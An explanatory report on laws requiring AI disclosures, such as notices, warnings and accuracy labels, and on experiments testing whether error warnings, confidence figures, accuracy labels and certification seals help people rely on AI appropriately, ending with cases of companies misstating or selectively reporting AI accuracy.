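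Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law has required a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. This disclosure is closer to a statement of limits than the identity notice is, but parents cannot tell from it which products may be unsuitable or for which children.

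The Business Council wanted New York to copy a Colorado rule that, like Article 50, exempts cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. It gave the rule's start date as February 1, 2026, but Colorado's legislature postponed the law before that date. The exemption would also have suited New York's bill poorly, because it may be obvious that a chatbot is an AI even when users can't easily tell that a particular answer is wrong.

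### Duties to disclose accuracy and limits

Article 13 of the AI Act requires much more detail, but that detail is for deployers. For high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates, the provider must supply instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and the measures used, and the known circumstances in which it may perform worse or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use it.

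Suppose a bank buys a system that predicts which borrowers will default. The instructions might show that it is less accurate for people with short credit histories, and the bank could then have an employee review those applications. The bank would not give this information to an applicant with a short history. A separate article requires the bank to tell her only that it uses such a system in decisions about her. Providers must publish the instructions for many high-risk systems in an EU database, where she could look them up, but the Act does not require a version written for her.

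The May 2026 agreement delayed the start of Article 13 from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's main duty to disclose a model's limits covers general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. Since August 2025, their developers have had to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to those companies, except for some open-source models.

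### Sector rules and the comparison with Form CRS

Some rules apply to a single kind of decision. New York's pricing law covers shopping, health regulators have their own rules on documenting medical AI, and New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since 2023. Under the city's rules, an employer must publish a summary of an independent audit that compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of the group it selects most often, the ratio in the summary is 0.75. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

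Form CRS gives every investor information on a standard set of topics before she commits to a firm, so that she can compare firms. The table compares the AI duties on these features.

| Duty | Recipient | Standard content | Arrives before a choice | Helps compare providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York A3411-B (vetoed) | Every user | One message | Not necessarily | No |
| EU Article 50 on chatbots | People who talk to the system | One fact | By the first interaction | No |
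| Companion chatbot laws | Users of companions | One fact, often repeated | Sometimes | No |
| EU Article 13 | Deployers | Set list of topics | With the product | Partly |
| New York pricing law | Shoppers | One fixed sentence | Yes, beside the price | Only on use of personal data |
| New York City hiring law | Job candidates and the public | Set figures | Yes | On selection rates, not accuracy |

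A3411-B had the most uniform content and would not have helped users choose between chatbots, because one that errs once in a thousand answers would have carried the same notice as one that errs once in five. Article 50 can help people who would rather deal with a human, if the company offers that option.

Article 13 comes closest to Form CRS in content but has a similar weakness, because providers must cover the same topics without having to run the same tests. One vendor may report 95 percent accuracy on easy cases and another 90 percent on hard ones, so a bank that picks the higher figure may choose the worse system. The bank can at least hire an expert or run both systems on its own past loans before signing a contract, which someone choosing a chatbot at home is unlikely to do.

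## Warnings that an AI system can be wrong

People see a general warning, such as the notice in the vetoed New York bill, when they already have an AI system's answer. The warning makes them more accurate only if they reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting too many of the right ones. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments that show both effects. They also tested whether people kept making the system's mistakes after it was removed.

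### Errors copied from a biased assistant

Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. The first 60 pictures came with labels that the instructions described as an AI system's recommendations, though the researchers had fixed them in advance without a real model. The labels were wrong on ten pictures, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours, and right on the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without labels.

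Participants who got a warning saw it once, before the first of these pictures. In experiment 1, which had 175 students, one group read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In experiment 2, all 198 participants read that AI can help reduce human error, and half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that had no AI at any point.

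| Experiment | What participants read about errors | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on the same type of picture, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI to use | 4% | 6% |

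Participants followed the AI's correct recommendations 98 to 99 percent of the time in every group, warned or not. The warnings therefore caused almost no underreliance, but this was easy to avoid because participants who doubted a label could look at the cells and see the answer. In experiment 3, people without the AI classified about 97 percent of the first 60 pictures correctly. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about tax law usually can't work out the right answer just by looking at the question.

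Experiment 2 is the best evidence that a general warning works, since the warned group made reliably fewer errors. In experiment 3, the same wording hardly reduced copying while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group's later errors did not differ reliably from those of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably when compared directly.

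Vicente and Matute also recommend stating a system's error rate rather than its accuracy. Experiment 1 gives some support for this but does not establish it. The "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, and it never differed reliably from the "80% correct" group.

The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy copied the most errors on the pictures, even though they later estimated its error rate more accurately than either informed group. They estimated that it had been wrong 22 percent of the time, and the true figure was 17 percent.

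### Disclaimers attached to every answer

Real chatbots usually keep their warning on the screen or repeat it. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a repeated disclaimer in a Canadian university course on databases. The 199 students who completed the assignment could use a tutor built on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The experiment's three-by-two design separated information about the tutor's purpose from warnings about its reliability. Before using the tutor, students read its full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a short summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text. For half of the students, regardless of which text they had read, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the answer.

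Students first answered a question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled this question badly, and the average score, out of 1, fell by 0.10. It fell by 0.05 with the disclaimer and by 0.14 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred, so the result is only suggestive. Neither text about the tutor's purpose had a reliable effect on scores.

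Students who read about the tutor's goals expected more help from it than students who read an unrelated text, and were more disappointed afterwards. Describing what a system is for can apparently work as an advertisement. When asked what else they wanted to know, students mentioned accuracy statistics, a confidence figure for each answer, and citations they could check.

Because the tutor's help was mostly poor, the classroom experiment could not show whether the disclaimer also put students off good advice. It also did not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a larger online experiment by a partly different team, measured both rates. The researchers gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. They made the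 advice right half the time. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and answered again.

One group saw plain advice that recommended an answer and explained it. A second group saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with colour on the words the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument that implied the answer without naming it. The table covers cases where the participant initially disagreed with the advice.

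| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only version that clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. Highlighting and the implied answer also reduced overreliance, but they appeared to make some people reject correct advice. That effect could be due to chance. Even the disclaimer did not reliably improve final accuracy. Participants had answered only 36 percent of the questions correctly on their own, so those who rejected a wrong answer from the AI often kept their own wrong answer.

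The disclaimer's advantage also disappeared in the experiment's other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. If accepting advice is defined as moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 80 to 74 percent and of unhelpful advice from 61 to 53 percent. Neither change was reliable, and their similar size suggests a general loss of trust more than better judgement.

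A warning that ChatGPT has displayed, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", had no visible effect on medical students' decisions in one experiment. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed 15.9 percent of diagnoses with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. The researchers made every case ambiguous, so the advice was neither right nor wrong and the result cannot distinguish overreliance from underreliance. The students also rarely followed the advice, which left little for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

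### When rejecting more answers improves accuracy

The user's own ability helps explain these mixed results. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its user would get 60 percent of the questions right on her own, no matter which of the system's answers she rejects. If she accepts every answer, she gets 80 right.

If a user accepts all of an AI system's answers to 100 questions and 80 are right, she scores 80. If a general warning makes her reject ten of those answers at random, she gives up eight right ones on average. She gets six of those ten questions right herself, so her score falls to 78.

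With a better warning, she rejects ten answers, eight of which are wrong. She keeps 78 of the system's correct answers and again gets six of the ten right herself, for a total of 84 correct answers.

In both cases she replaces ten of the system's answers with ten of her own, six of which are right. She gains only if more than four of the ten answers she discarded were wrong. That threshold depends on her own ability, so it stays the same as the AI improves, but it becomes harder to reach because wrong answers become rarer.

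| AI system's accuracy | She accepts everything | She rejects 10 answers at random | She rejects 10 answers, including as many wrong ones as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 51 | 56 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| 80% | 80 | 78 | 86 |
| 90% | 90 | 87 | 96 |
| 95% | 95 | 91.5 | 96 |
| 99% | 99 | 95.1 | 96 |

Suppose a user who is 60 percent accurate on her own receives 100 answers from an AI system, and a warning leads her to reject ten and answer those questions herself. If the system is no more accurate than she is, rejecting answers at random doesn't lower her expected accuracy. If the system is 95 percent accurate, random rejection lowers her expected accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and she would have to pick out wrong answers eight times as well as chance to break even. If it is 99 percent accurate, the warning lowers her expected accuracy even if she picks out the wrong answer,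 because the other nine she rejects are right.

The participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments were more accurate than the AI, so almost any extra scepticism would have helped them. In experiment 3, people with the AI classified about 94 percent of the first 60 pictures correctly whether or not they had read the warning, three percentage points below people who worked alone. A warning that helps in such a task could do harm in one where the AI is much more accurate than its user.

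The result also changes if the user checks an answer instead of falling back on her own guess. Suppose she uses the 80 percent system for 100 answers and looks up ten of them at random in a source that lets her get 95 percent of those right. She would then have 81.5 correct answers on average instead of 80, after ten searches. "Check important info" is therefore better advice than "do not trust this", provided that people do check and have a reliable source.

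The example assumes that she does equally well on the questions the system gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the same questions are hard for both, as with the LSAT questions, she gains less by rejecting wrong answers. The example also counts every mistake equally, but a hospital might accept a small loss of overall accuracy to prevent a few copied errors that could kill someone.

### Early, late and repeated warnings

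A warning can appear before people use a system, beside each answer or after they have read an answer. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared messages shown before and after a one-sided article on trickle-down economics. The researchers generated the article with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Others read ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article.

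The late disclaimer changed neither people's trust in AI-generated information nor the article's influence on their views. The early passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not reliably make the article less persuasive. All the AI-written articles in the comparison were misleading, so the experiment could not measure acceptance of accurate AI text. The drop in general trust is still a concern, because it could extend to accurate answers.

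In a second experiment, a correction that came after the article and addressed its claims did reduce the article's influence, but only the early passage and the late correction together removed it entirely. What people read about the article's content apparently mattered more than when they read it. The early passage was also much longer than the late disclaimer and gave reasons, so the study does not separate the effect of timing from these differences. A test of timing alone would show people the same wording at different points.

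*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 500 people, found a similar gap between trust and judgement about large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as sources of health information. Reading about the models' risks lowered participants' trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the models. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. These outcomes are attitudes and don't show how many right or wrong answers people would accept.

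There is little direct evidence on how users respond to a warning they have already seen a hundred times. Participants in Vicente and Matute's online experiments finished in about 14 minutes, and those in the LSAT experiment typically took less than ten. Bo and colleagues caution that their disclaimer might stop working over long use because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They suggest varying the warning or showing it only where errors are common.

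*The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective even among its 52 respondents, who were mostly young, well educated and technically literate. The study relied on their ratings of trust and correctness and did not measure whether they noticed the disclaimer or accepted fewer wrong answers. It leaves the effect of repetition to future experiments.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that displayed warnings about risks during people's own conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. The paper recommends focusing warnings on serious concerns and limiting repetition, citing earlier evidence that people pay less and less attention to computer security warnings. Its own comparison between weeks is weaker evidence of an effect, because the differences could reflect changes in what people asked the chatbots or their growing awareness that the study was about risk.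 The extension also sent parts of conversations to another model for analysis, so tailoring warnings to users can reduce their privacy.

### Uncertainty about a particular answer

Unlike a general warning, a warning about a specific answer can help people choose which answers to reject. The user in the example should reject an answer only when its chance of being right is below her own, which is 60 percent. If the warning gave an accurate figure for that chance, she would know when to reject the answer.

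Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested the effect of showing accuracy and confidence figures to 272 people who judged whether individuals in US census data earned more than $80,000. The AI was a random forest, a conventional prediction program that combines many decision trees, and it was right on 80 percent of the cases shown. One group worked without the AI. Each of the other groups saw its prediction, either alone or with one of the following: a general statement that it was correct 80 percent of the time, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. Everyone learned after each case whether they had been right.

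The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that the extra figures were suitably low for half and misleadingly high for the other half. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing only the prediction. If someone follows three answers for every one she rejects, doubling the odds means following six for every one she rejects.

| Information added to the prediction | Odds of following right answers | Odds of following wrong answers with a low figure | Odds of following wrong answers with a high figure | Final accuracy |
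|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.0% |
| "Correct 80% of the time" | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 79.6% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 82.5% |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 81.5% |

People working alone scored 78 percent, and only the groups with case-by-case information did reliably better. The general statement made people follow right answers more often. It may also have made them follow wrong ones more often, but those increases were not reliable. An accuracy figure can therefore raise reliance as well as lower it, probably depending on how good people expected the system to be.

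The column for misleadingly high figures shows that when the AI was confidently wrong, displaying its confidence nearly tripled the odds that people would follow it. The gain in overall accuracy depended on the mix of mistakes the researchers chose. If a system is confident about most of its mistakes, displaying its confidence could leave users worse off.

The form of the signal also matters. The highlighting in the LSAT experiment was also specific to each answer, but it marked single words, which can reflect a model's uncertainty about wording rather than about the fact. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. In the bean-jar task, the share of participants who almost completely adopted helpful advice fell from 47 to 30 percent. A sentence saying that the final answer may be wrong might have been easier to use than words highlighted in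 red and pink.

Adding explanations or sources to an answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources, which readers can check, increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

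Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on AI advice in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies studied. They find more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail. In a study they cite, Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three tasks. These descriptions fall between a general warning and a confidence figure. For example, a legal chatbot might carry a note that it often invents case citations, without warning about its other answers.

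There is still little evidence for warnings that name the subjects where a system is error-prone, such as citations. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared error-prone subjects with safer ones in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people would check the citations and keep trusting the rest. They also point out that companies are unlikely to volunteer some of the more effective signals, such as an admission that the system has no data behind an answer. General warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, and many companies already use them. A law that requires only a general warning therefore leaves out the information companies have more reason to withhold.

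### How a fixed legal wording goes stale

A warning that an AI system's outputs may be inaccurate stays true as long as the system makes any mistakes, but its effect on users can change as the system's accuracy changes. In the worked example, rejecting answers at random does not lower the user's accuracy when the system is 60 percent accurate. If the system improves to 95 percent and the warning still makes her reject ten answers at random, those rejections lower her accuracy by 3.5 points.

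A warning that appears with every answer also becomes easier to ignore as the system improves. When accuracy rises from 80 to 99 percent, the share of wrong answers falls from one in five to one in a hundred. A user who checks every answer and rarely finds an error may reasonably stop checking, and then the warning will not help her when an answer is wrong. A warning that users ignore, or that leads them to reject answers needlessly, no longer does what lawmakers wanted.

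More specific warnings can go out of date sooner. A statute that required chatbots to warn about invented citations would mislead users if developers fixed that fault and another became more common. A fixed error rate in a warning would also mislead them if the system's actual rate changed. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it carried an explicit warning about bias. The warning influenced them more than what they could see of the model's performance. An outdated warning could also turn people away from a system after its developers have fixed the fault.

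A law could specify what a warning must cover but let the company choose the wording. It might require the company to state where its current model most often fails, update the statement with each new model, and test whether the statement leads users to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Firms that wrote their own text for Form CRS often played down their conflicts of interest and described their fees vaguely, and AI companies could do the same. Lawmakers could limit that risk by specifying the test a statement must pass, including how far users' acceptance of right answers may fall.

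## Accuracy labels in a market of good and bad AI systems

An accuracy label, unlike a general warning, might help people choose between AI systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, put 330 people in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems and varied what the labels showed. In each round, participants either made a decision themselves or delegated it to one of ten systems. The SEC designed Form CRS for a similar choice, in which investors decide how much to delegate and to whom. Unlike Wan and Lighthall, Erlei and colleagues measured whether participants chose well. They had set the accuracy of every system, so they knew which choices were better, and they paid participants for correct answers.

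### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how "lemons", American slang for cars with hidden defects, can drive good cars out of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what the average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling. The average car is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners of good cars stop selling.

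The same could happen with AI. Suppose an answer from a good system is worth 27 coins to a buyer, an answer from a bad one is worth 4.5, and a good answer costs its maker 18 coins to supply. When three systems in ten are bad, the average answer is worth 20.25 coins, and makers of good systems can cover their costs. When five in ten are bad, the average falls to 15.75 coins, and makers of good systems lose money on every sale. As they leave, the average falls further. Labels that reliably separated good systems from bad ones would stop the decline, because buyers would pay more for the good ones.

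Erlei and colleagues kept the price and the mix of systems constant, so their experiment shows only how buyers respond to information.

### How the experiment worked

Participants decided whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. If they delegated a decision to an AI system, its answer counted as their own. They learned immediately whether each answer was right and earned 30 coins, about ten US cents, for each correct one. The researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

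The AI systems were hypothetical. Good ones were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 15 percent as the bad systems' error rate, but the payoffs and earnings are consistent only with 15 percent accuracy.) Each system had one score for accuracy on a test and another for the quality of its training data. The data score represented how well the system's test performance would carry over to new cases. Good systems scored high on both. All bad systems had poor data, but one in three still did well on the accuracy test.

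Erlei and colleagues tested markets in which three, six or nine of the ten AI systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw a label giving each system's accuracy as about 90 percent or about 65 percent. Each combination of market and labeling had 50 participants. Another 30 people saw both accuracy and data quality, but only in the market with nine bad systems.

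The researchers did not tell participants how many systems were bad, but people who saw the labels could work it out. They knew that one in three bad systems would carry the high label, so two low labels among the ten meant three bad systems, and six meant nine.

The low label would mislead a reader who took it literally. A system labelled 65 percent sounds more accurate than a person who is right 55 percent of the time, but every system with that label was right only 15 percent of the time.

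### The value of a high accuracy label

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with the high label is good:

P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λβ)

Here λ is the share of bad systems in the market. All good systems carry the high label, and a bad system carries it with probability β = 1/3.

A high accuracy label is weaker evidence that a system is good when more of the systems on the market are bad. Suppose there are ten systems, and the high label goes to every good one and a third of the bad ones. If three systems are bad, seven good systems and one bad one carry the label, so a labelled system has a seven in eight chance of being good. If six are bad, four good systems and two bad ones carry it, and the chance falls to two in three. If nine are bad, one good system and three bad ones carry it, and the chance falls to one in four.

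Whether to delegate also depends on how well the participant would do alone. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies of these tasks, that people would be right 55 percent of the time, which earns an average of 16.5 coins per decision. They count those coins as what a participant gives up by delegating. A good system earns 27 coins and a bad one 4.5. With six bad systems, a system with the high label earns on average two-thirds of 27 plus one-third of 4.5, or 19.5 coins, 3 more than the participant would earn alone. The table shows the average gain or loss per delegated decision.

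| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a system with the high label is good | No information | Accuracy label | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | +3.75 | +7.69 | +10.5 |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | −3 | +3 | +10.5 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | −9.75 | −6.38 | +10.5 |

The paper's payoff table matches these figures only for the market with six bad systems, and no single price would produce all of the table's numbers. The signs match in every case, so the predictions do not change. With three bad systems, the average participant should delegate whether or not she sees labels. With six, she should delegate only if she sees them. With nine, she should answer on her own unless she also knows the data quality.

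### What people did

Participants followed these predictions only loosely. Across the groups with no information or accuracy labels, they delegated about 60 percent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 percent when six were and 33 percent when nine were. They delegated too little in the best market and too much in the worst. They also overestimated the number of bad systems in the best market and underestimated it in the other two, and their guesses barely improved with experience.

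Accuracy labels had no reliable effect on how often people delegated. The estimate is least certain in the market with three bad systems, where the data are compatible with anything from a one-third drop in the odds of delegating to a more than fourfold increase. In that market, the share of people who delegated every decision in a task rose by 16 percentage points.

The labels did change which systems people picked. The table compares each labelled group with people who had no information in the same market.

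| Bad systems in ten | Information shown | Odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system (no information = 1) | Extra coins per ten decisions | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 0.09 | +36.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 0.40 | +23.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 0.45 | +8.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | Below 0.01 | +91.4 | 3.0 |

All the earnings gains are statistically reliable except the 8-coin gain in the market with nine bad systems. Erlei and colleagues conclude that labels almost entirely offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six, but the benefit appears smaller in their figures. Without labels, the doubling cost people about 39 coins per ten decisions. With labels, people in the market with six bad systems still earned about 14 coins less than people without labels in the market with three, so the labels recovered a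 little under two-thirds of the loss.

Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people used the labels less effectively as bad systems became more common. They report that participants picked bad systems 15 percentage points too often when six were bad and 55 points too often when nine were, but they do not state the benchmark. It cannot be random choice among the systems with the high label, because with nine bad systems that would mean picking a bad one 75 percent of the time, and 55 points more would exceed 100 percent.

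Odds give a fairer comparison. A person who picks only systems with the high label, instead of picking at random, reduces her share of bad picks from 30 to 12.5 percent, from 60 to 33 percent or from 90 to 75 percent, depending on the market. In each case, her odds of a bad pick fall to a third of what they were. Participants' odds fell to 0.40 and 0.45 times their original level in the two worse markets, close to the 0.33 expected from following the label. These odds come from a statistical model and only approximate the raw shares, but they suggest that the problem was more that the label itself became less useful than that people read it badly. With three bad systems, participants' odds fell further than following the label alone should achieve, and the paper does not explain why.

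Some participants were more accurate than the market and others less, so delegating did not suit everyone equally. Labels did not increase the share of people who made the better choice between delegating and answering for themselves. They did help people pick a better system once they had decided to use AI.

Full information did not solve this problem either. Participants who received it could identify the one good system with certainty and knew that it was far more accurate than most people, yet they delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions. A participant who made the other 12 or 13 decisions themselves, at a loss of 10.5 coins each, would lose about 133 coins. Erlei and colleagues put the actual average loss at 147 coins, out of roughly 810 that full delegation would have earned.

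This is underreliance, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that it came from overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust of AI, though they tested none of these explanations. The 147 coins were also worth well under a dollar, and some people may have given them up because they found judging hotel reviews more interesting than clicking on the same kind of system 30 times.

### A true label on a bad system

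In the market with nine bad systems, the high label was true of all four systems that carried it, since each had scored about 90 percent on the test. But three of the four were bad systems. A person who picked one of the four at random and delegated to it would be right about 34 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent alone.

The accuracy label harmed people because it left out data quality. When people could also see data quality, they almost stopped picking bad systems and earned about 83 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw accuracy alone. The label steered people's choices, and here, unlike in the Form CRS experiment, the better choice is known. Every fact on the label was correct, but a reader who trusted it would still end up worse off than if she had ignored AI.

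Erlei and colleagues found no reliable evidence that high labels drew more people into using AI in the worst market. The labels did not keep people away either. Participants could have inferred from six low labels out of ten that nearly every system was bad, but that inference takes two steps, and many may have looked only for the highest figure.

The same label had very different effects in different markets. A regulator who tested it in a market where three in ten systems were bad would find that it raised earnings and steered people to good products. If the regulator then required it in a market where nine in ten were bad, the label would still be true but do little good. Testing a label's wording on readers cannot reveal this difference, because the label's effect depends on how many bad products qualify for it.

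Erlei and colleagues recommend simple, enforceable labels over exhaustive technical disclosure, partly because people earned about as much with accuracy labels in the best market as with full information in the worst. But that comparison changes both the market and the disclosure, so it can't isolate the effect of disclosure. In the one market where they tested both kinds of disclosure, the fuller one did far better, and it added only one item.

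### How far the results apply to real AI products

The bad systems in the experiment were right on only 15 percent of yes-or-no questions, which is far worse than a coin toss and much worse than most poor products. If they had been right half the time, each mistaken delegation would have cost 1.5 coins instead of 12, and people would have gained much less by avoiding them. Such systems are also harder to recognise from experience, so buyers could depend more on labels.

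Unlike real buyers, participants also knew how often bad systems earn a high label, a figure the Bayes calculation requires. The researchers admitted only people who had answered every question about the instructions correctly, so their participants probably understood the labels better than ordinary customers would.

The groups were small, and the market was fixed, so sellers could not respond to the labels. If labels attract customers, makers have a reason to improve their systems, but also to raise their test scores without improving anything else. Labels could therefore work better or worse in a real market than in this experiment. Erlei and colleagues mention pricing and sellers' strategies as topics for later experiments.

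### Labels that certify a system

Most AI labels that researchers have shown to consumers either certify that a system meets a standard or rate it from low to high, without giving an accuracy figure. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) reports an early study of such labels, with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Participants wanted labels more for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, than for low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations.

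Later experiments had mixed results on whether certification changes people's attitudes. In three experiments, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) found that a certification label raised people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it, and that a label listing the principles behind the certificate raised both more. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, though people trusted a system more if they trusted the institution that issued its seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), but understood those seals least.

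Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested labels on a decision similar to the one Form CRS is meant to inform. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. The adviser was a human or one of three versions of an automated "robo-advisor". The first version had no assurance, the second had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and the third had a mathematical proof that it worked as intended.

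| Adviser | Average sum invested | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no assurance | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Robo-advisor, verified | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

Among the robo-advisors, the differences in trust and in the sums invested could easily be due to chance. The only reliable difference was that participants had a stronger sense of knowing how the robo-advisor worked when it was verified than when it had no assurance. The descriptions may have weakened the labels' effect because they also stated what each assurance did not cover, such as that certification did not guarantee that the robo-advisor worked correctly.

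People can also read more into a seal than it certifies. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers who saw a seal covering an online shop's business and security practices also expected better products. Wording alone can have a similar effect. In Dorsch and Deroy's (2024) *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change their judgments of specific driving scenarios, but people who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent.

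People find it easier to value a label that removes all doubt. In an experiment on AI personalisation, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) offered people a privacy label that guaranteed no data leak. Their average bid was close to the theoretically optimal one, although people who chose personalised AI tended to overpay. Few real labels can come with such a guarantee, and valuing a label that is wrong in a third of bad cases requires the sort of reasoning that people in Erlei and colleagues' market found hard.

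Of these certification experiments, only the privacy study had a benchmark for judging whether users chose better. If a certificate raises trust in every system that carries it, it will also raise trust in a bad system whose fault the certifier missed. A rise in intention to use AI, such as de Almeida and colleagues found, is therefore a shift in choice but not yet evidence of better choices.

### When makers choose the test

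The closest real case to a bad system with a high label is Workado's detector of AI-written text, which the company advertised as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and that independent testing had found the detector only 53 percent accurate on general content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) attributes the gap to the underlying model having been tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. Even a genuine high score on student essays would have been little use to them.

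The FTC made its order against Workado final on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not claim that its detector works unless it has reliable evidence and the claim is not misleading. The order binds only one company, and it came after customers had relied on the company's accuracy figure.

AI developers can mislead buyers with real results by choosing which ones to publish. They usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by developers as common, and notes that outsiders have reported lower scores than the developers on some of the same benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. An undisclosed policy there allowed developers to test several versions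 of a model privately and withdraw results.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The scores a buyer would have seen side by side therefore did not describe any single model.

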